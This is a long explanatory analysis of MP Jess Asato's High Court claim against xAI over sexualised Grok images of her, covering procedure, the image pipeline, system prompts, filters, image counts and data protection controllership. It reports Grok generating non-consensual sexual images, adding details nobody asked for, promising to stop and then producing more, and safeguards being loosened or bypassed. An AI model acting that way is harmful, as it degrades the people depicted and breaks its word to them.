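# Jess Asato's claim against xAI: is an AI developer liable for images its users asked for?

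## The claim, the parties and the state of the case

Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, is suing xAI, the American company that develops the chatbot Grok, over sexualised images and videos of her that Grok produced from January 2026. She filed her claim at the High Court in London on 3 June 2026. Users of the social media platform X can address Grok in a post, and its reply, including any images, appears in public. Users typed the requests for the images of Asato and Grok generated them, so the legal question is who is liable for them.

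The users are the obvious candidates for liability, and neither side disputes that they wrote the prompts. Asato argues that the developer is liable too, because of the way it designed and trained the system. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, described the claim as a test of whether an AI developer is liable for sexualised images its users generate. Slaughter and May (2026), a London law firm, believed it to be the first claim in the English High Court over non-consensual intimate deepfakes, and noted that nobody had yet tested English data protection principles or privacy rules against the output of generative AI. The judge will therefore have little direct precedent to go on. No court has ruled on any part of the claim, so Asato's allegations about what xAI did and xAI's answer to them are both untested.

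### From the first post to the claim

Asato had campaigned for 18 months to outlaw nudification apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). Grok's image feature, launched in December 2025, gave a mass audience a similar ability. Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato’s Grok case* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced three million sexualised images, 23,000 of them depicting children, in the eleven days before xAI restricted the feature to paying users. The images of Asato came slightly later, so the estimate is not evidence about them.

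On 6 January 2026 Asato condemned the use of AI to undress women without their consent, calling it "sexual assault designed to degrade and humiliate". Users began asking Grok for such images of her around 11 January, and on 12 January she posted that she had not consented. These dates come from JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images*, a legal news report that sets out her pleaded case.

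By Asato's account, xAI moved Grok's "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription around 9 January, before users targeted her. The offence of creating a non-consensual intimate image, meaning a real or fabricated sexual or intimate picture of someone made without consent, took effect only in February, after the first images of her were made. JURIST reports that Asato relies on that offence in her civil claim, so the lawyers will have to address the timing.

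The material includes pictures of Asato in a bikini. It also includes a video, made from a television interview she gave, in which a group of men assault her. The video shows no nudity, and Asato has acknowledged that neither does much of the other material. Her complaint is about consent, and she also alleges that Grok added sexual details no user had asked for.

Asato reported posts to X in February, and X refused in March to take them down. She told WIRED, according to Tech Times UK, that X repeatedly rejected complaints from her and others, and removed the material only after a lawyer made contact. The claim followed in June. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said he supported it "100%", and more than a hundred campaigners and organisations signed a joint statement backing her. Political support has no bearing on liability, but it helps explain why the claim has drawn attention at such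 an early stage.

### The companies and the lawyers

Asato is the claimant. Her solicitors are the firm AWO, where Lucie Audibert and the legal director, Ravi Naik, act for her. Slaughter and May understood in June that AWO had instructed Marie Demetriou KC, a senior barrister, to argue the case.

The defendant has changed its name twice in a year. Asato sued it as X.AI LLC. ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the business rebranded as SpaceXAI in July, five months after the rocket company SpaceX bought it. By the time it answered the claim in October, it was SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, or SpaceXSI. All these names refer to the developer of Grok, and "xAI" remains the clearest.

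Press accounts often say loosely that SpaceX owns both xAI and X. The primary source is SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a stock market flotation document dated the same day as Asato's claim. It records that xAI acquired X Holdings Corp., the parent of the social media business, on 28 March 2025, and that SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings Corp. on 2 February 2026. When Grok produced the first images of Asato, the developer and the platform therefore already belonged to one group, but SpaceX had not yet bought it.

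The companies in that group remain distinct. Offlimits (2026), a Dutch organisation that brought its own case over Grok, addressed its summons to X.AI LLC, trading as Grok, and separately to X Corp. in Texas and X Internet Unlimited Company in Dublin. Under English law, one company is not liable for another's acts merely because they share an owner. Asato therefore has to show that xAI itself did something unlawful, and X's refusal to remove posts in March will not be enough on its own.

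The dispute refers repeatedly to developers, deployers and hosts. A developer designs, trains and instructs an AI model. A deployer offers a model to users in its own product, whether or not it developed the model. A host stores and shows content that its users supply. Asato is suing xAI for what it did as developer and for the images it published, which people saw on the service X.

### What she has to prove, and what she wants

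Asato's High Court claim is a civil action, so it can end in compensation and court orders but not in a conviction. She has to prove her facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning that they are more likely true than not. The claim is separate from the investigations that Ofcom, which oversees online safety, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, opened early in 2026. Asato had to base her claim on other law because, as Audibert told Computer Weekly, the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, gives victims of a breach no private right of redress.

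Asato bases her claim on two areas of law. The first is misuse of private information, a civil wrong developed by English judges. A defendant commits it by using or disclosing, without sufficient justification, information in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. The second is data protection law, chiefly the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. It governs personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, who decides, alone or with others, why and how to process that data. Asato says that xAI was the controller both for the design, training and instruction of Grok and for the images it published.

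The two grounds are separate causes of action with separate tests, so Asato could win on one and lose on the other. Some reports treat them as one. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), refers to misuse of private information "under the Data Protection Act".

She asks the court for a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully and for damages, including aggravated damages, which compensate for the extra injury caused by the way a wrong was committed. She also wants a compliance order under section 167 of the 2018 Act, which would require xAI to delete the images and stop Grok from producing more.

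### The July filing

English civil cases proceed largely on paper before they reach a courtroom. The claimant starts with a claim form, which names the parties and briefly outlines the case. The particulars of claim, which the claimant may serve later, set out the facts, the legal grounds and the orders sought. The defendant responds with a defence, stating which allegations it admits, denies or requires the claimant to prove.

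Asato's particulars of claim, in claim number KB-2026-002373, became public on 28 July. The case is in the Media and Communications List, the part of the King's Bench Division that handles privacy, data protection and defamation. Several outlets took the document for a new step in the case. JURIST wrote that she had "filed a request" for a court order that Tuesday, and PYMNTS wrote that she had amended her legal action to seek one. MLex's *UK lawmaker Asato seeks court order to stop xAI’s Grok generating deepfakes* (2026) more carefully described new court filings that showed what she was seeking.

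The demand for preventive measures was part of the claim from the start. In June, before the claim documents were available, Slaughter and May listed among the remedies an order that xAI cease all further illegality, and gave measures to prevent a recurrence as an example. The particulars specified that xAI would have to delete every copy of the images and "implement effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok could neither generate images of Asato nor train on her data.

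The July filing also does not appear to have been an application for an interim injunction, a temporary order that a judge can make to preserve the position before trial. None of the reports mentions one, and Asato wants a different type of order. A court can make a compliance order under section 167 only once it is satisfied that someone has infringed the claimant's data protection rights. This reading fits Naik's description in The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) of an order to bring the systems into compliance "if xAI refuses to do so". On 28 October Tech Times UK reported that no such order had been granted. If the court never heard an application, the lack of an order is not evidence of how a judge views the merits.

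### Which images came down

The two sides' statements disagree on whether all the images have come down. In June, Naik said his firm had already secured the removal of the offending images, according to Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* (2026). JURIST reported that the particulars published in July still asked for an order that xAI delete every copy.

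xAI's own defence goes most of the way to resolving this. According to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a Reuters report, the company's lawyers said that it had removed the images of Asato that breached its terms, including the assault video, and went on to defend others that it had allowed to remain available. Some images, then, stayed up, and they stayed up by decision. The June statement was too broad if Naik meant every image. He may have meant the worst of them, or those his firm had complained of by then. Audibert's remarks in July point the same way. Speaking of victims' experience in general, she said that a lot of the content reported to X never came down or took ages to, and that complete removal often needed several rounds of correspondence even with lawyers involved.

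According to Reuters, xAI argues that no sensible viewer would think the pictures it left up were real. xAI may need to rely more on its other arguments for the video, which it says broke its rules.

In any case, removal does not end the claim, because damages compensate for harm already done. Asato has compared xAI to the maker of a faulty car, and a later recall does not help people the fault has already hurt.

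### The defence, and what comes next

xAI's defence bears the date 29 October 2026, and Reuters reported on it on 20 November. The company denies liability on both grounds. On privacy, it argues that reasonable people would understand the remaining images to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so that Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, its arguments include that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It also says that she is not entitled to the order she seeks.

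Asato replied in a press statement on 19 November that the company "wants to have it both ways". She said it admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details of its own, drew images from across the internet and published the results from an account it controls, yet claims to be a neutral bystander. This list of admissions is her characterisation of the defence, and Claims Journal quotes it without confirming each item from the document. If it is accurate, the parties agree on much of what happened and differ mainly over how the law applies.

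Asato may now file a formal reply (a press statement does not count as one). Disclosure usually follows, and each side must then hand over relevant documents, including ones that hurt its own case. This stage may matter more here than in most privacy claims, because allegations about design choices are hard to prove from the outside and xAI presumably holds most of the records of those choices. Audibert told Computer Weekly that Asato and her lawyers have "very limited information" about how Grok works, because the makers of such tools publish nothing about their algorithms. The court had set no hearing date when the particulars came out in July, and the November report on the defence mentions none.

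## How a user's request to Grok became a published image

A user posted a request for a picture, and Grok's account replied with the picture attached. Anybody could see both posts, but Asato's lawyers cannot see the steps in between, most of which xAI designed. How much of an image came from the user and how much from xAI's design is a question of fact, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

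| Step | Who made the choice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source photo or video | The user; Asato says xAI gathered images too | She says the defence admits xAI's part |
| Request | The user | Neither side disputes it |
| System prompt | xAI | xAI publishes its prompts |
| Prompt rewriting | xAI | Asato says the defence admits it |
| Image or video model | xAI | Asato says the defence admits that xAI built the model; the effect of its training is her allegation |
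| Output filters | xAI, with X announcing some limits | Asato alleges that xAI weakened them |
| Publication | xAI, by Asato's account, on X's service | News reports document the public replies; she says the defence admits control of the account |
| Resharing | Users, through X | General reports only, nothing specific to Asato |

### The photograph and the request

Making such an image took no technical skill. A user could upload a photograph and ask Grok to change what the person in it was wearing, according to Fedorczyk's *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* (2026), an expert comment from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) traced the surge to late December 2025, when Grok apparently began granting many requests to alter pictures that other people had posted. From then on, users could ask Grok to alter any photograph of a public figure on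 X. Asato's account of the assault video suggests that they could use footage too.

Grok could produce sexual content before the outcry began. TechSpot dates its "spicy mode", a setting for such content, to August 2025. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that people had used the Grok account on X to make explicit deepfakes since that summer. If that is right, xAI had months to notice what the account was posting.

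### The instructions xAI gave Grok

Every request reached Grok together with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model for all its users. xAI publishes the prompts for its chat assistant and its X reply bot on GitHub, a code-sharing site. When the Ars Technica reporter Ashley Belanger examined them in January 2026, xAI had last updated the safety instructions about two months earlier, around November 2025. Her article, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* (2026), quotes several lines. *Safety Instructions* (2025), posted by the GitHub user pre63 and last active on 9 December, is a fuller copy with the same wording.

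Asato's lawyers rely on a few of these lines. According to JURIST and a Reuters report on GDN Online, Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" under the prompts and was instructed to "assume good intent". It was also instructed to "not provide assistance to users who are clearly trying to engage in criminal activity". The copy from pre63 prohibits help with child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions. In a copy of another Grok prompt, which the user elifuzz posted, the line on adult content directly follows an instruction to decline when a user explicitly asks for sexual content of a minor.

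The lines in the claim look less reckless when read with those prohibitions, but the prohibitions do little to protect an adult in Asato's position. The list of disallowed activities in pre63's copy has twelve entries, including child abuse, chemical weapons and ransomware, and none covers sexual images of real adults made without consent. Another line tells the model not to enforce additional content policies.

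That leaves the general instruction against crime. In January, creating a non-consensual intimate image was not yet an offence in England, although Fedorczyk notes that in 2023 the Online Safety Act had criminalised sharing one. The model would also have had to infer criminal intent from a short request that gave no reasons.

The high threshold for refusing was company policy. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, describes a "basic refusal policy" under which xAI trains and instructs its models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells safeguards for AI products, told Belanger that "clear intent" means nothing operationally to a chatbot. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and he acknowledged that he was making assumptions about xAI's internal checks. But a rule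 about the user's state of mind is hard to apply when the model has only a sentence and a photograph.

xAI has several answers available on the prompts. The permission in pre63's copy concerns "fictional" adult content, and the examples given under "assume good intent" are about words such as "teenage" and about AI-generated invoices, not about pictures of politicians. The copy is also for the Grok 4 assistant, while the images of Asato came from the bot on X, which may have had different instructions. Nor can anyone assume that the published text was the text in use. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in July 2025 that a line which Grok's own account of an earlier scandal had blamed appeared nowhere in the published history, and that xAI updated the repository by hand.

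Tech Policy Press also cautions more generally that system prompts show what a developer intended, which may differ from how the system performs. Asato is suing over design choices, so a document that records xAI's intentions helps her. But to connect it to a particular image, she will need xAI's records of the instructions in force on the day Grok generated it.

### Rewriting, and details nobody asked for

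In prompt rewriting, a system expands or rewords the user's request before the image model receives it. Developers do this because image models tend to produce better pictures from detailed descriptions than from a few words. As a result, the user may not have written the description that produced the picture.

According to JURIST, Asato alleges in her particulars that the assault video includes elements no user had requested, such as the pulling up of her clothing. In November she said that xAI had admitted in its defence to rewriting requests to add graphic details.

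The extracts that Claims Journal quotes from xAI's defence do not settle whether the company disputes Asato's account. xAI denies that it determined the content of users' prompts, but this is consistent with her account because it concerns only what users typed, not what Grok did with the words afterwards.

Asato's statement that xAI "pulled images from across the internet" could mean that xAI collected pictures to train the model, or that Grok found a picture of her to answer a request. The Grok 4 prompt that pre63 copied lists a tool for searching for images by description and another for viewing the frames of videos on X, so Grok could fetch pictures itself. But the prompt describes the search tool as a way to illustrate answers, not for finding pictures to edit. Which meaning is correct matters mainly for data protection law, where the court will ask what xAI did with her data and who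 decided it.

The added details could also have come from the image model, which learns associations from its training pictures. Georges explained that an innocent phrase can produce a revealing image if the training data links the two. In August 2025, Grok had already generated nude images of Taylor Swift without anyone asking for nudity, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026; "CSAM" means child sexual abuse material).

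If xAI kept the rewritten prompt, a judge could compare it line by line with the user's request. An association in the training data is much harder to find, and experts may disagree about whether it caused a given detail. Under either explanation, the user did not choose the detail. xAI could reply that it only filled out a scene the user had already asked for, and that argument is somewhat persuasive for the assault video.

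Clare McGlynn, a law professor who studies image-based abuse, and her co-authors distinguish two kinds of abuse involving chatbots in *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026). Abuse is "chatbot-driven" if the chatbot initiates and perpetrates it without particular prompting from the user, and "chatbot-enabled" if the chatbot helps a user commit it, for instance with advice on stalking. The images of Asato do not fit neatly into either category, since users asked for sexualised pictures of her and, on her account, Grok added things that made some of them worse. Only those additions fully meet the definition of chatbot-driven abuse, although the report discusses image-based sexual abuse as a whole under that heading.

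Fedorczyk, whose title uses the same term with a question mark, concluded that "the real perpetrators are not machines but humans". A court will have to take a similar view, because it cannot hold Grok liable. If Grok added something nobody requested, the legal question is whether that addition is attributable to xAI. McGlynn's term helps separate the additions from the request, but it does not answer that question.

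### Filters and publication

A filter can check a request before the model acts on it, or check the finished image before anyone sees it. Georges recommended doing both with systems separate from the image generator, because the biases that cause the generator to produce a bad image also make it bad at detecting the problem. He had the impression that xAI relied on Grok to do its own checks.

Asato alleges that xAI weakened its existing safety filters. Press reports give this some support, though none of it concerns her images. Computer Weekly cites a CNN report that Musk, unhappy about "over-censoring", asked staff in 2025 to loosen Grok's restrictions, and that three members of the safety team left soon afterwards. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is suing over his dismissal, says he complained about thin safety resources after xAI released an image model in December 2024. His claim,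 Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint* (2026), also says that a co-founder resisted guardrails for Grok 4 in July 2025. But Kim's specific warnings concerned weapons and political bias, so they provide little evidence about image filters.

Outsiders cannot tell which filters were running in January. The researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS that she could not see Grok's internal safety systems. She also said that effective safeguards are difficult to build and that users find creative ways around them. Whether a court can order xAI to build better safeguards is a question of remedies.

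After Grok made an image, its account posted it as a public reply, so requesting an image on X was almost the same as publishing it. With most image generators, the user receives the picture privately and then decides whether to publish it. Lawfare describes how users could make requests in replies to the person they wanted to harass, who then received each image as a notification. Ars Technica reported a programmer's observation that users could not delete what the Grok account had posted, even when the image went beyond their request.

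Grok made the requested picture, which then appeared under Grok's name. This fits poorly with the company's public position at the time. Fedorczyk recounts that on 3 January Musk said anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences "as if they had uploaded illegal content". But a person who uploads a picture already has it and posts it from their own account.

Asato says that xAI controls the account. The public record is less clear, because X announced several of the limits on what the account would do, and a judge may want to know which company could switch the account off. After an image was published, X continued to display it and other users could repost it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled Grok's images in early January and found 101 sexualised images of children. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, reports that 29 of them were still publicly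 accessible on 15 January.

### How many images Grok posted

The centre's estimate of about three million sexualised images comes from that same sample. Grok posted some 4.6 million images on X between 29 December and 8 January, and the centre drew 20,000 of them at random, as MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports. The centre then used AI to help classify them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* (2026), 12,995 of the 20,000 (65%) were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. Applying these shares to all 4.6 million gives estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images, 23,338 of them showing children.

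With a sample of 20,000 images, the margin of error on the 65% is less than one percentage point, which changes the larger figure by about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 images, and the same calculation gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. These margins are valid only if the images were classified correctly, and judging age from a generated picture is bound to involve some error.

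The centre counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual. It did not test whether the person had consented or was real, so a picture like the Grok image of himself in a bikini that Musk shared on 31 December would count. The method therefore does not support MLex's headline, which described all three million images as deepfakes. The figure also understates Grok's total output, because the sample covered only images posted on X and left out those made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

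The New York Times made a separate, more cautious count. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, with a selection checked by hand. It analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January and estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Grok had produced 311,762 images in total in the nine days before Musk's posts of 31 December, so its output rose about fourteenfold.

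Other researchers reached different proportions. Genevieve Oh's analysis classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised, according to TechSpot. The non-profit AI Forensics, cited by Fortune, examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The studies covered different days and used different criteria, so it is not surprising that their results differ, but they all describe a very large volume of images.

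These numbers are relevant to what xAI knew, though they don't prove anything about a particular picture of Asato. By the time users requested images of her, Grok had been publicly posting such images for well over a week, Ofcom had contacted the company, and Musk had publicly warned people about using Grok to make illegal content. xAI would find it difficult to argue that this misuse was unforeseeable.

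### Which restrictions applied to the images of Asato

The first restriction, which limited image creation through Grok on X to paying users, came shortly before the first images of Asato. Conger and colleagues date it to 8 January, while Holyrood and Futurism, a technology news site, give 9 January. Futurism noted that paying users could still get Grok to undress people in images, and that Grok's website still produced such images for free.

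Asato mentions in her particulars that "spicy mode" was restricted to subscribers, which may be the same event or a second one affecting another feature. The difference hardly matters for the images of her, because neither change would have stopped a subscriber.

The second restriction came on 14 January, when X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to the news digest *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* (2026), this applied everywhere, to both paying and non-paying users. A separate limit covered the generation of such images more broadly, but it applied only where they were illegal, so people in Britain may have lacked its protection until the creation offence took effect in February.

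The first images of Asato, from around 11 January, therefore date from a gap of about three days in which the only barrier on X was a subscription fee. xAI had no rule in place to block them, even though the problem was already notorious, and that may be worse for xAI than failing to enforce a rule. Some reports mention her case alongside Grok's failures after the mid-January limits, which can give the false impression that Grok made all the images of her in breach of xAI's own rules.

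For images made after 14 January, Asato could point to a safeguard that failed. The date of the assault video matters most, but the press reports do not give it. Even if the video was made after 14 January, it is unclear whether the new rule covered it. The rule was about showing people in revealing clothing, and the video depicts an assault, although it might have fallen under the rule because it shows her clothing being pulled up.

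### What later tests found

Conger and colleagues found that after the mid-January limits, the Grok account on X largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but still produced pictures of them in other close-fitting clothes. So the companies could change Grok's behaviour within days once they decided to. The limits did not extend to the app or the website, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* (2026) likewise reported that the standalone app could still undress real people in images.

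In early February, Reuters tested Grok after the new curbs and found that it still generated sexualised images of people, even when users explicitly warned that the subjects did not consent. According to Claims Journal, X and xAI did not address detailed questions from Reuters about this. Reuters' reports on Asato's case summarise the result in a sentence and don't give the number of attempts, so they show that the safeguards could fail but not how often they did.

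The detail about consent is still damaging. A system instructed to assume good intent might miss a hidden motive, but these users had stated the consent problem outright. Ashley St. Clair, who is suing xAI in the United States, gave PBS a similar account, in which Grok said it would stop producing images of her and then produced more, and more explicit ones. A chatbot's written promise is generated text and need not affect what the image model does next.

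In April, NBC found that people were still using the feature to make sexualised deepfakes, according to Computer Weekly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation in June found explicit AI-generated images of famous women still on the Grok platform. The June finding is weaker evidence that the safeguards were failing, because old images can stay online after a developer has stopped its model from making new ones.

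American states were still bringing cases at the end of the year. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026) reported that Virginia and Oregon alleged weak safeguards in November, and MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported a further suit on 1 December, alleging that the companies ignored warnings from staff. These are allegations, not new tests, and NBC's report from April is the latest of these findings about newly made images. It is therefore uncertain how Grok would respond today to a request for a picture of Asato.

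## Data protection law: did xAI decide how Asato's data was used?

Most duties in data protection law fall on the controller, so Asato has to show that Grok made the pictures, that they contained or came from her personal data, that xAI processed that data, and that xAI was the controller when it did so. A judge will consider whether xAI broke its duties only if she shows all of this. According to JURIST, she accuses xAI of breaching Articles 5, 6, 9, 21 and 25 of the UK GDPR.

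### Is a fabricated image personal data?

The UK GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Lawyers consider each part of that definition separately, as the textbook chapter *Definitions in the GDPR and Territorial Scope* (2019) recommends. Asato should have little trouble showing that she is identifiable. The assault video started from a television interview she gave, and a picture nobody could recognise as her would have been useless to the people requesting it.

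The words "relating to" leave more room for argument. xAI could argue that a picture of an invented body in an invented scene contains no information about Asato, although no report attributes that argument to the company. The leading authority against it is *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script. The EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and it counted even the examiner's comments as the candidate's data. A picture requested to degrade Asato is linked to her by its purpose and effect, however much of it is false. The legislation also gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would make little sense if false information fell outside the definition.

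Asato has a simpler argument based on the original photograph. A news photograph of her is plainly personal data, and the definition of processing includes "adaptation or alteration" as well as "dissemination or otherwise making available". A system that edits the photograph therefore processes her data, even if a judge doubts that the edited version is also personal data.

That route is unavailable for any picture Grok made from a written description alone. For those pictures, the court would have to rely on *Nowak* or find that the model itself holds data about her. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, advised in December 2024 that whether a model holds personal data depends on the model, but its opinions do not bind English courts.

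xAI has argued that sensible viewers would recognise the remaining pictures as fake, but Reuters reported this as an answer on privacy. It does not help much here, because information can be personal data whether or not anyone believes it.

### The test for a controller

Under the statute, a company is a controller if it "determines the purposes and means" of the processing, alone or with others. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. *Controllers and processors* (2022), a guide from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes controllers as those who make the decisions about processing and have overall control of it. In the regulator's view, a company's role depends on what it does in practice, and a contract cannot settle it.

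A court has to apply this test separately to each operation for which Asato says xAI was the controller, so she could succeed on some and fail on others.

**Training.** xAI chose what to train Grok on and why. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, explains that developers who choose the types and sources of training data are controllers for its initial collection and curation. Developers hardly dispute this. But Asato must show that xAI's training data included her. It probably did, since many photographs of any MP are online, but she needs disclosure to prove it. Even then, the breach would be largely separate from the images she complains of, because a model trained without any data about her could still have edited a photograph of her that a user supplied.

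**Instructing the model.** When xAI wrote the system prompt in 2025, it processed no data about Asato. This is a gap in the pleaded case as JURIST summarises it, because a company is the controller of particular processing of data, not of a product. The instructions are still evidence about the later processing. By telling Grok to assume good intent, xAI decided how Grok would treat a request about Asato months before anyone made one. That was a decision about the means of processing, and it took effect each time Grok generated an image.

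The user and xAI both made choices about each image. The user chose Asato as the subject and the sexual theme, while xAI chose the model, its instructions and the filters. According to Asato, xAI also rewrote the user's request.

xAI's answer, as Claims Journal quotes it, is that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Nobody disputes that as a statement of fact. As a legal answer it is incomplete, because the test concerns the purposes and means of processing, and the content of a prompt is only one part of those. A fuller version of the argument would be that xAI supplied a general-purpose tool and knew nothing of Asato, so the user alone decided why anyone should process her data. On that view xAI is like a cloud storage company whose customer saves a defamatory letter.

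The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *Google Spain* (2014). A man objected to old newspaper notices that appeared when people searched for his name. Google had not written the notices or chosen the searches, but the court held that it was a controller because it decided the purposes and means of its own search service. xAI also runs its own service for its own commercial purposes. The comparison is imperfect because Google had collected and indexed the pages before anyone searched, while xAI may have held no picture of Asato until a user pointed Grok to one.

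Prompt rewriting would weaken xAI's answer further. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts to determine the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. If Grok added sexual details the user had not requested, xAI was no longer just carrying out the user's instruction. xAI could argue that rewriting is an automatic step that no employee directs, but xAI chose to include that step, and the law has always treated people as controllers of automated processing.

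**Publishing.** The user asked in public, but the service was designed so that Grok's account would also answer in public. If Asato is right that xAI controls the account, publishing may be the processing operation that best supports her claim, after training. If X controls it, xAI will say that another company published the images. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court of Justice held that the operator of an advertising website was a controller for an advert that a user had placed there, but that ruling is more relevant to hosts.

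### What the regulator has said about AI developers

The ICO considered these roles before the Grok affair, in a consultation it opened in August 2024. It received 16 responses, and five of the seven organisations that responded through its survey agreed with its analysis. The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* reports that the regulator kept its position.

That position concerns "closed-access" models, which customers can use but cannot download and change. The ICO thinks the developer of such a model is unlikely to be able to claim that it is only a processor once the model is in use. The developer usually influences what the ICO calls "overarching decisions", such as the choice of training data, architecture, risk mitigations and distribution method, which largely determine in advance how the model will handle data. The ICO therefore thinks the developer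 and deployer are more likely to be joint controllers.

Technology companies accepted that they were controllers during development but objected that they had too little influence over later use to be controllers at that stage. One company added that joint control creates confusion and argued for clear contracts instead. xAI's defence resembles the argument about influence, which the ICO has already declined to accept as a general rule.

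Asato should not rely too heavily on this guidance. It does not bind a judge, and it deals with developers and their business customers, while xAI is blaming individual members of the public. It also makes a developer's role depend on the facts of each case. Slaughter and May's *Who's who in the GenAI supply chain* explains that a developer at the deployment stage could be a joint controller, a processor or have no role. The reasoning still fits Grok fairly well, because a member of the public using Grok has even less say over architecture and risk mitigations than a business customer does.

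### Joint control with users or with X

Asato does not have to prove that xAI alone decided how her data was used. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* describes joint controllers as two or more controllers who together determine the purposes and means of processing the same data, and says they need not be equally responsible. Two Court of Justice rulings show that even a party with little influence over the processing can be a joint controller.

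In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. A regional regulator ordered the company to deactivate the page because nobody had told visitors about the cookies, and the company replied that Facebook was responsible for the processing. The court held that the company was a joint controller, even though it never saw the underlying data. The company had enabled Facebook to collect the data by opening the page, and had influenced the processing by setting criteria for the statistics. The court added that merely using a social network does not make someone a joint controller.

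*Fashion ID* (2019) concerned an online clothes shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it and had no Facebook account. The court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, since it had chosen to embed the button and gained publicity from doing so. But the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

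In both cases the dispute was about the smaller party, which had used somebody else's technology. Facebook had designed the system, and its role as a controller was hardly in doubt. xAI's position is closer to Facebook's than to the shop's, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that the people using its technology made all the decisions. xAI can answer that Facebook wanted the visitors' data for its own advertising business, while xAI gained nothing from a picture of Asato in particular. A judge would then have to decide whether running a popular image service is a sufficient purpose.

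*Fashion ID* also helps xAI, because the court limited the shop's responsibility to the operations it had influenced. On that reasoning, xAI might be a controller when Grok generated and first posted an image but not when strangers copied it elsewhere.

Users could be joint controllers too. A guide for Northern Irish businesses, *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)*, notes that the law exempts people engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". The Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing information on the open internet falls outside that exemption, so a user who requested an image in a public post probably cannot rely on it, though someone who made one privately in the Grok app might be able to. Even then, the exemption would not cover xAI, because the recitals to the legislation state that it still applies to those who provide the means for household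 processing.

The High Court must generally follow EU rulings made before the Brexit transition ended on 31 December 2020, provided the legislation has not materially changed. All of these rulings except *Russmedia* were made before then. *Wirtschaftsakademie* and *Fashion ID* interpreted the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but its definition of a controller was the same in substance. The only later British change to that definition is a cross-reference about processing required by legislation. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from the older EU rulings, so xAI could ask them to on appeal. English judges may take newer rulings such as *Russmedia* into account but need not follow them.

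### One picture under the five articles

Suppose that on 12 January a user found a news photograph of Asato and asked Grok for a version showing her in a bikini, and that Grok's account posted the result. Suppose also that xAI was a controller when it generated and posted the picture. The five articles then raise different questions.

Under the general principles in **Article 5**, personal data must be accurate and processed lawfully, fairly and transparently. The controller must also be able to show that it has complied, which helps a claimant who knows little about how Grok works. Fairness depends largely on what people would reasonably expect and on whether the processing harms them without justification. An MP expects newspapers to print her photograph and people to mock her, but she does not expect an American company's software to undress her in an image her constituents can see, so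 a breach of the fairness principle is probably the easiest to establish for this picture.

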